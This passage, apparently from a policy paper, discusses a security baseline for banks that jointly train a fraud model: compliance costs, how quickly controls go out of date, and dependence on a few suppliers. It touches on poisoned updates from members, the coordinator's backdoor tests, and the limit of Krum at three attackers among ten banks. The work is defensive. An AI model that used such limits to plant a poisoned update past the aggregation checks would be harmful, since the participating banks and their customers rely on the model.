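*Small banks can't afford it.* Much of the cost of a control doesn't depend on how many payments a bank handles. AuditXYZ's *SWIFT CSP* puts the cost of complying with Swift's programme at $30,000 to $300,000, without citing a source. If complying with a training baseline cost $100,000 a year, that would be 2.5 cents for each of a small bank's 4 million training records and 0.4 cents for each of a large bank's 25 million. Some small banks might leave, and the remaining banks would no longer benefit from their knowledge of unusual frauds.

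Swift reduces this burden by applying fewer controls to banks with simpler connections and by letting banks use internal assessors. Under certain conditions, a bank can also rely on the previous year's assessment. Applying fewer controls would be risky in shared training, because a small bank with a simple setup can still send a poisoned update. It would be better for large banks to pay for part of small members' assessments. This would be in their own interest, because they run the same model and would lose the most money if it failed.

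*The controls will soon be out of date.* Swift published its 2026 version in July 2025, and banks can use it to declare their compliance until the end of 2026. A baseline for model training on the same schedule could not have mentioned XFED or the flaws that NVIDIA disclosed in FLARE in April 2026. Swift can issue an emergency version but rarely does.

This objection holds for lists of attacks and specific software versions. It is much weaker for hardware modules and separate training machines, which banks need time to buy and which will probably remain useful for years. The consortium could update these two kinds of requirements at different speeds. The coordinator runs the tests for backdoors, so adding a new attack to them every month would require almost no work from the members. The consortium would need to set deadlines of days for critical software updates.

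Participants in the Canadian workshop worried that many institutions could fail together if they depend on a few AI suppliers. A baseline that named one training package would create this problem in the consortium, because every bank would share that package's flaws.

Swift writes its controls in general terms to avoid naming products, and a training baseline could do the same, for example by requiring each bank to generate its own key without specifying the software. But banks might still choose the same package because it is the easiest to connect. The consortium could go further and let no more than three members use any one package, because Krum can withstand at most three attackers among ten banks. Ten banks would then need at least four packages that all work together, and the Canadian participants doubted that requiring different suppliers was a simple solution when there are so few.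 Until there are more suppliers, a common deadline for repairing flaws would probably protect the banks better than such a limit.
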